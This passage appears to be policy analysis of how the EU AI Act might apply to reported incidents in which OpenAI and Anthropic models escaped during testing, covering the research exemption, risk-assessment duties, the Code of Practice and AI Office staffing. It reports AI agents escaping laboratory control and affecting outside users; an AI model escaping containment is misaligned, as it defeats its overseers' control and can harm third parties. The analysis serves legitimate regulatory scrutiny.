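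A formal case could discourage companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public what had happened and now face possible fines, so another company might decide to disclose less. The Act limits this risk for serious incidents, because concealing one is itself a breach, but companies may be able to legally withhold near misses and minor escapes.

### Does the Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

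OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong defence, because Article 2(8) exempts from the Act any research, testing or development done before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them.

The exemption depends partly on which models escaped. Stan describes one of OpenAI's two models, Sol, as its flagship, and Faisal names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 alongside an unreleased Anthropic model. If a company was already selling a model in the EU when it ran the test, it would be hard to argue that the test came before the model reached the market. The defence is much stronger for the unreleased models. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU.

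Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could also argue that the incidents amounted to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 supports this argument, because it requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A company with advanced models on the market could therefore have a duty to consider what might go wrong in its own laboratory. That duty is difficult to reconcile with an exemption for development, and no court has yet done so.

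According to Faisal, Commission officials hold a broader theory that the exemption stops applying once an escaped agent has effects outside the laboratory, for instance on Hugging Face's users in the EU. This theory is stronger as policy than as a reading of the law. An organisation that has been hacked does not care whether the attack began as a test, but the exemption depends on the kind of activity and its timing, not on its consequences. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase describes planned trials outside the laboratory and does not easily cover an accidental escape.

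The outcome affects the value of signing the Code. Signatories agreed to manage systemic risk during development and when they use a model internally. If the exemption covers the summer's tests, OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken voluntary promises, but the Commission cannot punish them for that alone. If it doesn't, the duty to prevent such escapes comes from the Act and binds Meta equally, even though it didn't sign. Companies outside the Code therefore have a direct interest in the Commission's dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic.

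### Is the AI Office large enough?

Stan puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The two figures may cover slightly different groups, but both are far below the 100 people that the safety chapter's drafters called for in July 2025.

The unit has more than 30 companies to question and roughly one member of staff for each. Some of the copyright replies presumably go to colleagues elsewhere in the office. The unit's staff must also read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, and continue the informal dialogues. If the Commission opens proceedings, they will also have to build a case against two of the best-funded AI companies in the world.

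To help the AI Office, the European Commission has appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. They include specialists in model testing, cyberattacks and loss of control. The office is using the panel, whose members have put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. But most members also have jobs at universities or other organisations, and they advise the office rather than make its decisions. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. According to Mätzler, the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

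The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. Reports through these channels could save work by alerting the office to problems it would not have found in a company's own documents, but they will also give the same staff more material to check.

The shortage of staff helps to explain the enforcement record. Sending the same questions to 30 companies takes the AI Office little work, and it can tell from the replies which companies need closer attention. Evaluating a single model takes far more work, and the Commission has not announced an evaluation of any company's model. With a small team, it also makes sense to leave out companies that already answer the Office's questions, whether or not they have signed the code.

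Under this approach, a company that replies promptly and writes well may escape close examination even if its safeguards are poor, because the office has few people who can test its claims. The same risk applies to signatories' Model Reports and to gap analyses from companies outside the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. This would allow it to check more claims without first hiring dozens of permanent staff.
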